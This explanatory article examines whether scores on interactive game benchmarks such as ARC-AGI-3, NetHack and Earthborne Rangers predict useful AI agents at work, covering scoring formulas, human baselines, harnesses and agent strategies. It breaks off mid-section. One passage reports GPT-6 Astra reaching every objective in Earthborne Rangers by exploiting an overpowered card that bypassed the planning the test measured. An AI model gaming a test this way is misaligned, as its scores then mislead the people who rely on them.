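# Whether performance on open-ended interactive game benchmarks predicts economically useful AI agents

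## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Developers and outside testers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A game benchmark scores agents on how well they perform in games or game-like environments. An agent is an AI system that acts in steps, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies also sell agents for jobs such as writing software, filling in forms and preparing spreadsheets. Whether high game scores predict good performance in these jobs is an empirical question that became hard to ignore during 2026.

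The main reason is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it on March 25, 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. People can solve every game. The leading AI models scored below 1% at launch, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in the more generous of ARC Prize's two test setups.

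### The claim and who makes it

The case for reading such a score as a sign of usefulness starts from a point about information. An exam question comes with everything a candidate needs to answer it. In real settings information seldom just arrives, argues the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) in *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that describes the benchmark, so an agent has to get it by acting. The paper divides that ability into four parts:

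- Exploration is acting in order to find things out.
- Modeling is turning observations into a world model, a representation of how the surroundings change that lets the agent predict what an action will do.
- Goal-setting is working out which future state is worth reaching when nobody has named it.
- Planning and execution is finding a route to that state and changing course when the results are a surprise.

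The strongest version of the claim is that an agent that does all four in games it has never seen cannot be relying on recall, so the same abilities should help it in a new office.

ARC Prize came closest to stating the claim outright in May 2026, when its staff reviewed 160 recorded games by two models that had scored under half a percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents." ARC Prize expects agents at work to fail in much the same ways when they meet websites, internal tools and forms that nobody has described to them. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into the obvious plan of aiming the container and then pouring. Similarly, an agent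 could learn what every button in an accounting program does and still be unable to close the books.

Others had made the inference earlier from a far more familiar game. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three of the bosses in Pokémon Red, where an older version had failed to leave the house where the story begins. Anthropic expected an impact "far beyond playing games" because developers could build many kinds of agents on a model that keeps its focus and completes open-ended goals. In the talk *Measuring AGI* (2025), Greg Kamradt pointed out that models have read a great deal about Pokémon in training, so a finished game reflects both what the model learned during play and what it already knew. Kamradt is the president of ARC Prize, and the talk was partly a pitch for its next benchmark, but the objection is good. Kamradt proposed testing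 systems on 100 games that neither they nor their developers had seen.

In August 2026 NVIDIA, the chipmaker, announced in a headline that its agent system AVO had scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, "demonstrating" a general-purpose architecture for long-running autonomous agents. NVIDIA reasons in the opposite direction from ARC Prize, starting with useful work and moving to games. Its engineers first had AVO spend seven days speeding up low-level programs for graphics chips, and only then connected it to the games. Since the same system did well at both, NVIDIA concludes that the cycle of guessing, acting, observing and revising carries over between domains. This evidence covers only one system and two kinds of task, and the games were the 25 public ones, which ARC Prize excludes from its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for them.

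OpenAI was less explicit. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of the model, reports the ARC-AGI-3 score in the same paragraph as a boast about "the most demanding professional work," and readers could infer a link between the two.

### How open the games are

An open environment is a setting, such as a law office or a sales team's inbox, whose rules, relevant facts and possible events nobody has fully specified beforehand. An ARC-AGI-3 game is open in this sense only for the player, because its designers know the rules and wrote the condition for winning. They also used software to map the states a player could reach, and limited how often random play could solve a level to once in 10,000 tries. The game does not change while the agent thinks. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize itself describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and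 as falling short of the open-endedness of the real world.

ARC Prize's benchmark also requires a little less goal-setting than it first appears to, because ARC Prize tells the model in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The agent still has to discover what counts as winning, which is hard, but the game has a fixed answer. When a manager asks an analyst for "something useful on our competitors," success isn't defined until somebody reads the result and judges it.

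Every model tested runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. ARC Prize reports scores from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once its harness retained earlier reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and the agent that a company deploys may have a different harness.

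### Three readings of a score

People who cite a game score may mean different things by it. Naming these meanings helps because evidence for one may not apply to the others. We call an agent "useful" if it can finish work that somebody would pay for.

On the high-score reading, an agent that does very well in unseen games is economically useful. Anthropic and NVIDIA both lean toward this reading. A few agents that excel at these games but do poorly at economically useful work would be enough to refute it.

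On the low-score reading, an agent that does badly lacks something useful agents need. ARC Prize relied on this reading while scores were low. Its 2025 preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, said of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person.) The simple form of this reading was hard to defend from the day the benchmark came out, because the *ARC-AGI-3* paper itself credits coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex with considerable commercial success, at a time when the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.5% and 0.2% on the games. The paper argues that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and correctness can be checked exactly, as in programming. A low score would then be a warning only about work outside those conditions,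 provided the harness did not cause the low score.

Under the ranking reading, an agent that scores higher than another on games is also the better worker. A buyer choosing between products needs this reading to hold. It could be true even if games and work required unrelated skills, because models with more computing power and training might do better at both. In that case the ranking would still help the buyer, but a developer who trained a model on games to improve its office work would be wasting money.

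A written driving test is a rough example of how a test can support some conclusions better than others. It provides decent evidence that people who fail are not ready to drive, but poor evidence that those who pass can park. Among those who pass, marks probably don't help much in predicting who drives best.

### From score to value

The high-score reading needs the most support because getting from a leaderboard score to economic value takes several steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

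| Step | What has to hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability in new games | The agent met the games for the first time, without special preparation | The developer trained it on thousands of lookalike games |
| New games to open environments | Skill at uncovering fixed rules carries over to places without fixed rules | The agent looks for a winning state where there is none |
| Open environments to finished work | The agent also has the knowledge, tools and standards of the trade | The report reads well and contains a wrong figure |
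| Finished work to economic value | The work is worth more than it costs to run, check and correct the agent | Checking takes as long as doing the job by hand |

The full chain can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

Correlations behave even worse than that. Suppose that across many agents game scores correlate at 0.7 with some intermediate test, and that the intermediate test correlates at 0.7 with paid work. Most people would guess that games and paid work must then go together to some extent. They need not. If A is the game score, B the intermediate test and C the paid work, the lowest possible correlation between A and C is

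$$r_{AC} \geq r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

which here comes to 0.49 − 0.51, or just below zero. That is the worst case rather than the likely one. Still, it is a reason to prefer studies that measure the same agents at both ends over arguments that stitch the middle together.

Such studies estimate predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts performance on something else that matters. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats it as one part of construct validity, the broader question of whether a test measures what its makers intend. The ARC-AGI-3 games might measure the ability to learn from scratch very well and still forecast performance at work badly, if most work depends on other things. ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 people, which established that humans can solve them and how many moves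 they need, but not how well the scores forecast anything outside the games.

Many other benchmarks are like ARC-AGI-3 in this respect. Fodor (2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that a high score means little unless there is reason to think the benchmark gives a good estimate of performance on related real tasks, and that few benchmarks come with such evidence. The first point does not depend on the models Fodor discussed, which are long outdated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) sets a stricter standard, by which developers have validated few benchmarks, if any.

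Even when a benchmark resembles a job, we still need to check whether its scores predict performance in that job. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a study in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how models performed on real clinical records. The exams and the records at least share a subject, whereas colored-grid games have no subject in common with office work. This may be deliberate, as defenders of the games can argue, because the games test learning rather than knowledge. That is a reason to test whether game scores predict work performance, but it is not evidence that they do. Fodor warns that when people practice the components of an IQ test, their scores rise but become less predictive of how they perform elsewhere.

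### Two definitions of general intelligence

Some of the disagreement over what ARC-AGI-3 proves comes from different definitions of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's definition doesn't consider how efficiently a system learned its skills, so a system that had practiced every profession millions of times could meet it and still fail ARC Prize's.

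A system that fully met ARC Prize's definition should be able to learn almost any job, since job skills are among the skills people can learn. But no set of games samples the full range of skills that "any skill" covers. ARC Prize also measures efficiency in moves, whereas an employer would measure it in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $18 a game.

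Both definitions were relevant when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. With the provider adapter, the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize said the model had passed human parity by this measure. This result meets the learning standard as far as these games can test it. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%.

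OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that he left users to decide whether the model qualified. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the remark to the Charter's wording about economically valuable work. Brockman spoke more vaguely when a reporter asked whether the remark was a formal declaration, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a New Stack report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

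The evidence on the economic standard was thin. A work benchmark is a test in which an agent does professional tasks and is graded by professional standards. OpenAI's work benchmark, GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, but the Astra announcement gave no GDPval score, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted. OpenAI did publish percentages for several other professional tests, ranging from 40.9% on its internal data-science tasks to 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design. Those tests differ too much in difficulty and scoring for the percentages to be comparable, and none comes close to covering most paid work.

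## What game benchmarks measure and how they score it

ARC Prize calculated GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% by comparing the number of moves it made in each level with the number people needed, so the figure is not the share of games it won. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of the levels and of who those people were. Other game benchmarks use quite different scoring methods, so 20% on one can be a better result than 60% on another.

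### One game from the player's side

ARC Prize labels its games with four-character codes, such as g50t for one of the public games, because a descriptive name would give away part of the puzzle. In every game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and takes one action per turn. Each game uses some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and no text explains what each control does.

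*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that rewinding in g50t creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. A player who works this out can walk to a switch, rewind, and let the ghost hold the switch open. Later levels require several ghosts at once. Playing g50t involves all four abilities on ARC Prize's list: trying the rewind to see what happens, inferring that the ghost copies the old path, realizing that switches matter for winning, and planning a route for a ghost to repeat later.

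g50t has seven levels. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent built for these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public ones.

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are meant to give no advantage to players with knowledge from outside the game. They rely only on ideas that people pick up very early in life, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green never means "go." As a rough test of similarity, the designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

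ARC Prize divides the 135 games into three sets. Anybody can play the 25 public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. The other 110 games are held out, meaning that developers do not see them before their agents do. ARC Prize uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models such as Astra. These models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. ARC Prize reserves the last 55, the private set, for its prize competition. The held-out games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

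Holding games back prevents an agent from memorizing them, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize has some evidence that this happened with its earlier, non-interactive puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colors, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize takes this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, intentionally or not.

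### From moves to a percentage

For each level that the agent completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline $h_l$ by the agent's own number of moves $a_l$, squares the result, and caps it:

$$S_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An agent scores zero on a level it doesn't complete. Because the ratio of baseline moves to the agent's moves is squared, an agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level rather than 50%.

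The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. The tutorial therefore counts least. There is also a second cap. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The benchmark score is the plain average over games.

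Suppose a game has five levels and the agent gets through four of them:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 out of a possible 15, so the agent gets 37% for a game in which it completed 80% of the levels. The second cap, which is 10/15 or 67% for four completed levels, doesn't affect this score. If the agent had earned the maximum of 1.15 on all four levels, its average would have been 77%, and the cap would have lowered it to 67%.

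A middling score can come from very different agents. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as the baseline on each scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never completes the fourth scores 40%. Most employers would prefer the first agent because it finishes. Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup is ambiguous in this way. A score of 99.9% isn't, because an agent can only reach it by completing nearly every level at about human efficiency or better.

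Very slow agents do even worse than the formula implies. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent on any level once it has used five times the baseline number of moves. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and an agent that needs more moves than the limit gets nothing for that level.

The paper is inconsistent about the first cap. Its formula limits the ratio $h_l/a_l$ to 1.15 and then squares it, which would let a level earn up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rule, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. Fox and colleagues, who scored their runs with ARC Prize's official software, write the formula the same way.

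This affects how much strong results on some levels can make up for a weak result on another. An agent that earns the full bonus on the first four of five levels can take about 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could take 68% more.

ARC Prize introduced the bonus and a new baseline in April 2026, a few weeks after launch. Until then, the second-best human on each level set the baseline, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess put the lowest move count out of reach, so one lucky player could set a standard that skill alone would not meet. Also, a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

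Both changes made scoring more lenient, though at the time they raised scores by only about half a percentage point. They matter more for an agent that already scores near the top. Because bonuses can offset a weaker level, a score of 100% no longer necessarily means that an agent matched or beat the median human's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. In ARC Prize's data on Astra, for example, the run that beat the baseline on 96% of levels scored 98.6%.

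### Which humans set the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for paid sessions at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once. They received no instructions and, after 20 minutes, a prompt to wrap up. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" does not mean that a typical person can solve a typical game. All ten testers finished the public game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. ARC Prize's published counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the public games are the easier ones.

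The average person would therefore score well below 100% on ARC Prize's own scale. In g50t, three of fourteen testers finished, one completed five levels, and the rest completed three or fewer. Even if they had all played every completed level with perfect efficiency, the cap for unfinished levels would have kept their average score to about 34%. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an older model than Astra, averaged 56.3% on the same game when they gave it coding tools and a complete log of its moves. The human testers had no such help, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that AI passed the average tester on some games well before Astra.

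The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle move counts. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two counts, and that level has the most weight in the game's score. The most heavily weighted levels tend to have the fewest finishers, which makes their baselines less reliable.

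In *momom2's Shortform* on LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking," partly because ARC Prize takes the baseline only from people who succeeded. That is a fair criticism of the slogan. But leaving out the people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat, since they would presumably have needed more moves. When Astra "beats the median human," the median includes only people who completed the level, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

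### What the move count leaves out

Only actions that reach the game count as moves, so an agent can reason, run code and reconsider its plan without adding to its total. It can write a simulation of the game, search it for a winning route and then submit that route. Fox and colleagues watched GPT-5.5 do this in a maze-like game, where some of its routes were more than 50 moves long. ARC Prize deliberately counted only these actions because it wanted to know how much experience an agent needs in order to learn. It treated moves as a stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk together.

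How well counting actions measures efficiency depends on the job. A chemist whose every experiment takes a week and uses an expensive reagent should think a lot and take few actions. For a customer service agent, looking something up takes almost no time or money, and the customer notices the time spent thinking. The score doesn't account for time or money, although ARC Prize's leaderboard does show what each run cost.

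Harm is harder to measure by counting actions. A move that ruins the player's position counts the same as a harmless one, apart from the extra moves needed to recover, and the player can always restart the level. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that an agent that takes fewer actions has less exposure to hazards, which is true on average, but an agent at work can delete a client's records in one action. A high score is weak evidence of whether an agent would check before doing that.

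### Pokémon, NetHack and Earthborne Rangers

Three other game tests come up often in arguments about agents: the Pokémon runs that AI companies and hobbyists publish; NetHack, an old and notoriously difficult dungeon game in the BALROG benchmark; and a test by the research group Epoch AI that uses the card game Earthborne Rangers. The tests differ in how much the agent has to find out for itself.

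| Test | Exploration | Modeling | Goal-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, including what the controls do | Yes, from nothing | Partly: told to win, but not what winning is |
| Pokémon | Little, if the model remembers a guide | Little: the rules are widely documented | Very little |
| NetHack | Yes, of a new map | Some: rules familiar, dangers hidden | Little |
| Earthborne Rangers | Yes, of strategies and places | Some: the agent has the rulebook | Partly: must discover what earns points |

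Pokémon runs have no standard score, so people report how far the model got or whether it finished. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic showed the model completing Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had needed a much more elaborate harness.

Playing without on-screen maps is less impressive if the model has memorized the game's layout. Hu repeated Anthropic's run, read the model's reasoning and concluded in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that the result was real but relied on information that was not on the screen. The model wrote down "Oak's Parcel," an item the player has to deliver early on, 141 turns before the game showed it. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* attributes half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorized guides. That fraction is a guess, but the early mention of the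 parcel is hard to explain without memorization. In August Hu had the model play a second Pokémon game, and *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that it knew that game's region just as thoroughly.

An agent can also finish Pokémon with a good deal of help. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that isn't a language model and finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Claude Opus 5 helped it when it got stuck. Whoever writes the lists has already done some of the exploring. Comparing models is difficult too. A comment under *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* points out that even the harness for Claude's own public runs changed fairly often, and that the game takes too long and costs too much to run many times.

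The remaining challenge is persistence. A model that finishes the game has kept track of a plan over thousands of steps and recovered from mistakes along the way. This ability is useful in an agent, but it is very different from learning an unknown environment.

*BALROG* (2024) was designed to test agents on longer tasks than the few dozen steps that were usual in agent benchmarks at the time. Its six games range from puzzles that take a person seconds to NetHack, which can take years to master. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, each model starts with a list of valid actions with explanations, instructions for the game and a description of the scene in words. Models' training data also includes text about NetHack's conventions. But the game generates a new dungeon for each run, so no guide contains the map.

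BALROG scores NetHack from 0% at the start to 100% for winning. In between, it converts the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent has reached into the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. A score of 20% therefore means that about one in five human games at that stage ended in victory, not that the agent has completed a fifth of the game.

In BALROG's 2024 results for the *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model averaged 1.57%. The best single game on the leaderboard is now 20.61%, the highest of five attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Fox and colleagues reached 25.66% in a first game by adding their searchable log to GPT-5.6. When they let agents play five games in a row and keep the log, the best score in each series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for agents without the log. The highest score in any series was 40.8%. All five games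 in a series used the same random seed, so part of the improvement may come from remembering the dungeon.

Astra is thus close to perfect on ARC-AGI-3 and far from winning NetHack. The two scales aren't comparable, and BALROG's harness shows the model only its last 16 observations. Still, NetHack, far more than ARC-AGI-3, requires an agent to act carefully before it knows what the dangers are, because death ends the game for good, often after thousands of moves.

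*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests agents on a game that Epoch AI chose because it is complicated, mostly text, and obscure enough that models would not have memorized how to play it well. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test. The agent gets the rulebook and plays ten times, taking notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two playthroughs. The agent has to find out for itself what the objectives are.

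This design is the closest of the four to starting a new job, where there is a manual and a chance to practice but nobody lists everything that matters. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) makes a similar comparison, arguing that the core activity of figuring something out is similar in a game and in a job. That is plausible, but it needs testing, as the same assumption does for ARC-AGI-3.

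In results from July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Players build a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst, but each model used its favorite of the 32 possible deck types in at least half of its practice runs. Epoch AI thinks poor tactics lowered scores even more than deck choice did. The models kept taking on avoidable fatigue, the game's version of damage, which uses up the player's cards and ends each in-game day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took on 2.1 points of it per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert, and did not get better at avoiding it. Even when Epoch AI gave the models an expert's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

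In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved all 21 objectives in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026). The best human tester had found the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card because it bypassed much of the planning that the test was supposed to measure. ARC Prize similarly capped the reward for beating the baseline, so an agent gains very little from finding a two-move exploit in a 20-move level. Both choices make sense for measuring general learning, but they also remove some of the cases in which an agent finds a better method than the designers had thought of. At work, such a method might be very valuable, or it might be exactly what the client did not want.

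With the card banned, the leading models still do better on average than the median human, and occasionally match the best human. The comparison is rough because the human group was only 13 people from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators.

How much an agent gains from practice is more informative about its usefulness than its leaderboard score. Epoch AI measures this gain by comparing the normal score with the score from a separate run of two playthroughs, in which the agent knows it must do well immediately. In July the gains were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two to three. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the benchmark's note-taking setup held models back, so these gains may be underestimates.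 The leaderboard score cannot distinguish an agent that learned during the test from one that played well from the start, and earlier models had improved their scores entirely by starting better.

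## How agents solve unfamiliar games and what their software adds

An agent can win an unfamiliar game in different ways, some of which would be useless anywhere else. For example, pressing every button until something happens is reasonable in a puzzle that can be restarted without penalty, but it would be a terrible way to operate a company's payment system. Knowing how an agent got a high score therefore helps us guess what else it can do.

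### Mapping every screen

One method needs no language model and no training. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built an agent that draws a map of the game while it plays. Each distinct screen is a point on the map, and each action is an arrow leading from one screen to another. The agent works like this:

1. It splits the screen into single-colored pieces and hides anything that looks like a status bar, because a ticking move counter would make every screen look new.
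2. It sorts the pieces into five groups by how much they look like buttons, going by size, shape and color.
3. If the current screen has an untested action in the most promising group, the agent tries one at random and records where it leads.
4. Otherwise it follows known arrows to the nearest screen that still has one.
5. When it can't reach any such screen, it also considers the next group.

Splitting the screen into pieces matters most in games played by clicking. The player can click on any of 4,096 cells, and treating each piece as one button leaves far fewer choices.

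Rudakov and colleagues tested the agent on the six games of ARC-AGI-3's 2025 preview. With 4,000 moves per game, it completed 10 levels across the three private games, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for an agent in which GPT-4.1 wrote code. In eight-hour runs, which allowed up to 96,000 moves per game, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games.

The preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of moves only to break ties. This agent would do very badly now that ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human baseline, so the high scores of late 2026 must have come from a different approach.

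The map is useful only if the same action on the same screen always has the same result and the screen shows everything that matters. Rudakov and colleagues say the method would fail in games with chance or hidden information. It struggled in games with too many possible screens, such as ls20 from the third level on. Most websites don't meet these conditions. A page with a clock or an unread-message count looks new on every visit, and a text box offers a practically unlimited number of actions.

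Failed trials also have to do little harm. In the official preview run, a bug made the agent repeatedly choose an action that reset the game. It still came third, completing 12 levels instead of a likely 16. A loop like that in a live customer database would be a much bigger problem. Mapping might work in the test copies that software companies keep of their products, which they can reset at will, but few other workplaces have anything similar.

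### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can take fewer actions in the game if it works out the rules and then does most of its experimenting in its own simulation. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a harness in which a language model writes each game's rules as a Python program. The paper's running example is the game ft09, where clicking a cell changes it to the next color in a fixed order and certain squares show which colors their neighbors should have.

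The agent first turns the screen into a list of objects. It writes down its guesses about them in plain English, including doubts and open questions, and counts how often each action on each type of object had each effect. Then it writes the program and checks it against everything that has happened so far. If $s_i$ is the state of the game at step $i$, $a_i$ the agent's action and $r_i$ the game's signal that a level is complete, the program passes when

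$$\hat{T}(s_i, a_i) = s_{i+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{R}(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) = r_i$$

for every past step. Here $\hat{T}$ is the program's prediction of the next state and $\hat{R}$ its prediction of the signal. After a mismatch, the model has to revise the program. Once the program passes, the agent searches inside it for a series of moves that should complete the level, and plays them. If the game does something the program didn't predict, the agent drops the plan and treats the surprise as new evidence.

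On the 25 public games, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. Removing the running count of effects, which directs the agent toward things it has barely tested, lowered Opus 4.8's score to 58.2% and the number of games it completed from 20 to 12. In g50t, the game with the ghosts, the model went from completing all seven levels to completing none.

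The weaker version was still good at modeling. Courtis and colleagues looked at nine games in which the two versions completed different numbers of levels. The weaker version's programs captured 96% of the effects it had seen, but it had seen only 449 distinct effects, compared with 920 for the full system. It kept repeating familiar moves and never found the mechanic it needed. I expect agents at work to have the same weakness. For example, an agent could reason carefully about a shared drive and still fail because it never opened the right folder.

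*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, which uses the same basic approach. The agent writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against the record and uses it to plan. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those two scores are somewhat inflated, because whenever a game came out below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher result. An agent that scores 50 or 90 on a game with equal probability averages 70. Rerunning the games that scored 50 and keeping the better result raises that average to 80, even if the second run is no stronger than the first. The rule probably added less than that to Schema's scores, which are close to the maximum. It also requires a score to decide when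 to rerun, and an agent that has written a poor market report doesn't get one.

Rule-writing agents depend as much as mapping agents do on the same action always having the same effect. If an action seems to have two different effects in ft09, the agent can safely conclude that it has overlooked something and look for it. But a supplier may answer an email on Monday and ignore an identical one on Tuesday for no discoverable reason. A program that has to reproduce every past event exactly will never pass there unless it memorizes the exceptions. Courtis and colleagues say that handling chance or continuous change would require significant extensions.

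Parts of many jobs follow exact rules. Spreadsheets, databases and tax calculations mostly do the same thing every time, and an agent can work on a copy. A rule-writing agent also needs fewer real trials than a mapping agent, because most of its bad plans fail in simulation. It should therefore be more useful for tasks like reconciling accounts than for tasks that involve dealing with people.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

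GPT-6 Astra had no code tools in ARC Prize's two official setups, but it wrote notes. In the game s5i5, for example, it recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several colored mechanisms in a line that looks like algebra, followed by a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note listed which screen coordinates operated which control. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

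These notes are also a world model, but Astra has to work out the consequences of a move in its own reasoning because no computer runs them. When ARC Prize let it run code, in the PRO-LONG harness that Fox and colleagues built, it switched to writing programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a route finder, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what it saw. Writing programs looks to me like the same approach as writing the shorthand, but with tools.

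The improvement over earlier models is mostly in inferring the rules correctly. When ARC Prize reviewed games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the most common failure was identifying a real effect, such as a key that rotates an object, but drawing the wrong conclusion from it about how the game works.

With the provider adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline. Leading models tend either to miss a game's mechanics altogether or to understand them and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. Trials in office work can be slow, expensive or embarrassing, so Astra's need for so few is the most encouraging result of the three methods for offices.

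The shorthand works only when a situation fits into a few symbols. It can record a hub's rotation or a mechanism's length, but there is no equally compact way to write down what a client will accept. Astra can also take notes in ordinary sentences, but the game results don't show how good those notes would be. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and was delighted to see one here. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of the ability "THE key question" and expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems in open-ended real tasks. His prediction was a launch-day guess, though it fits what the games require.

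### What the two official setups change

In July, OpenAI said that ARC Prize's standard setup discarded its models' private reasoning after every move and kept only the visible reply. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 40 screens, and the start of a level could be deleted while the model was still playing it.

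The provider adapter avoids both losses, the second by summarizing old material, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in both setups at every reasoning effort:
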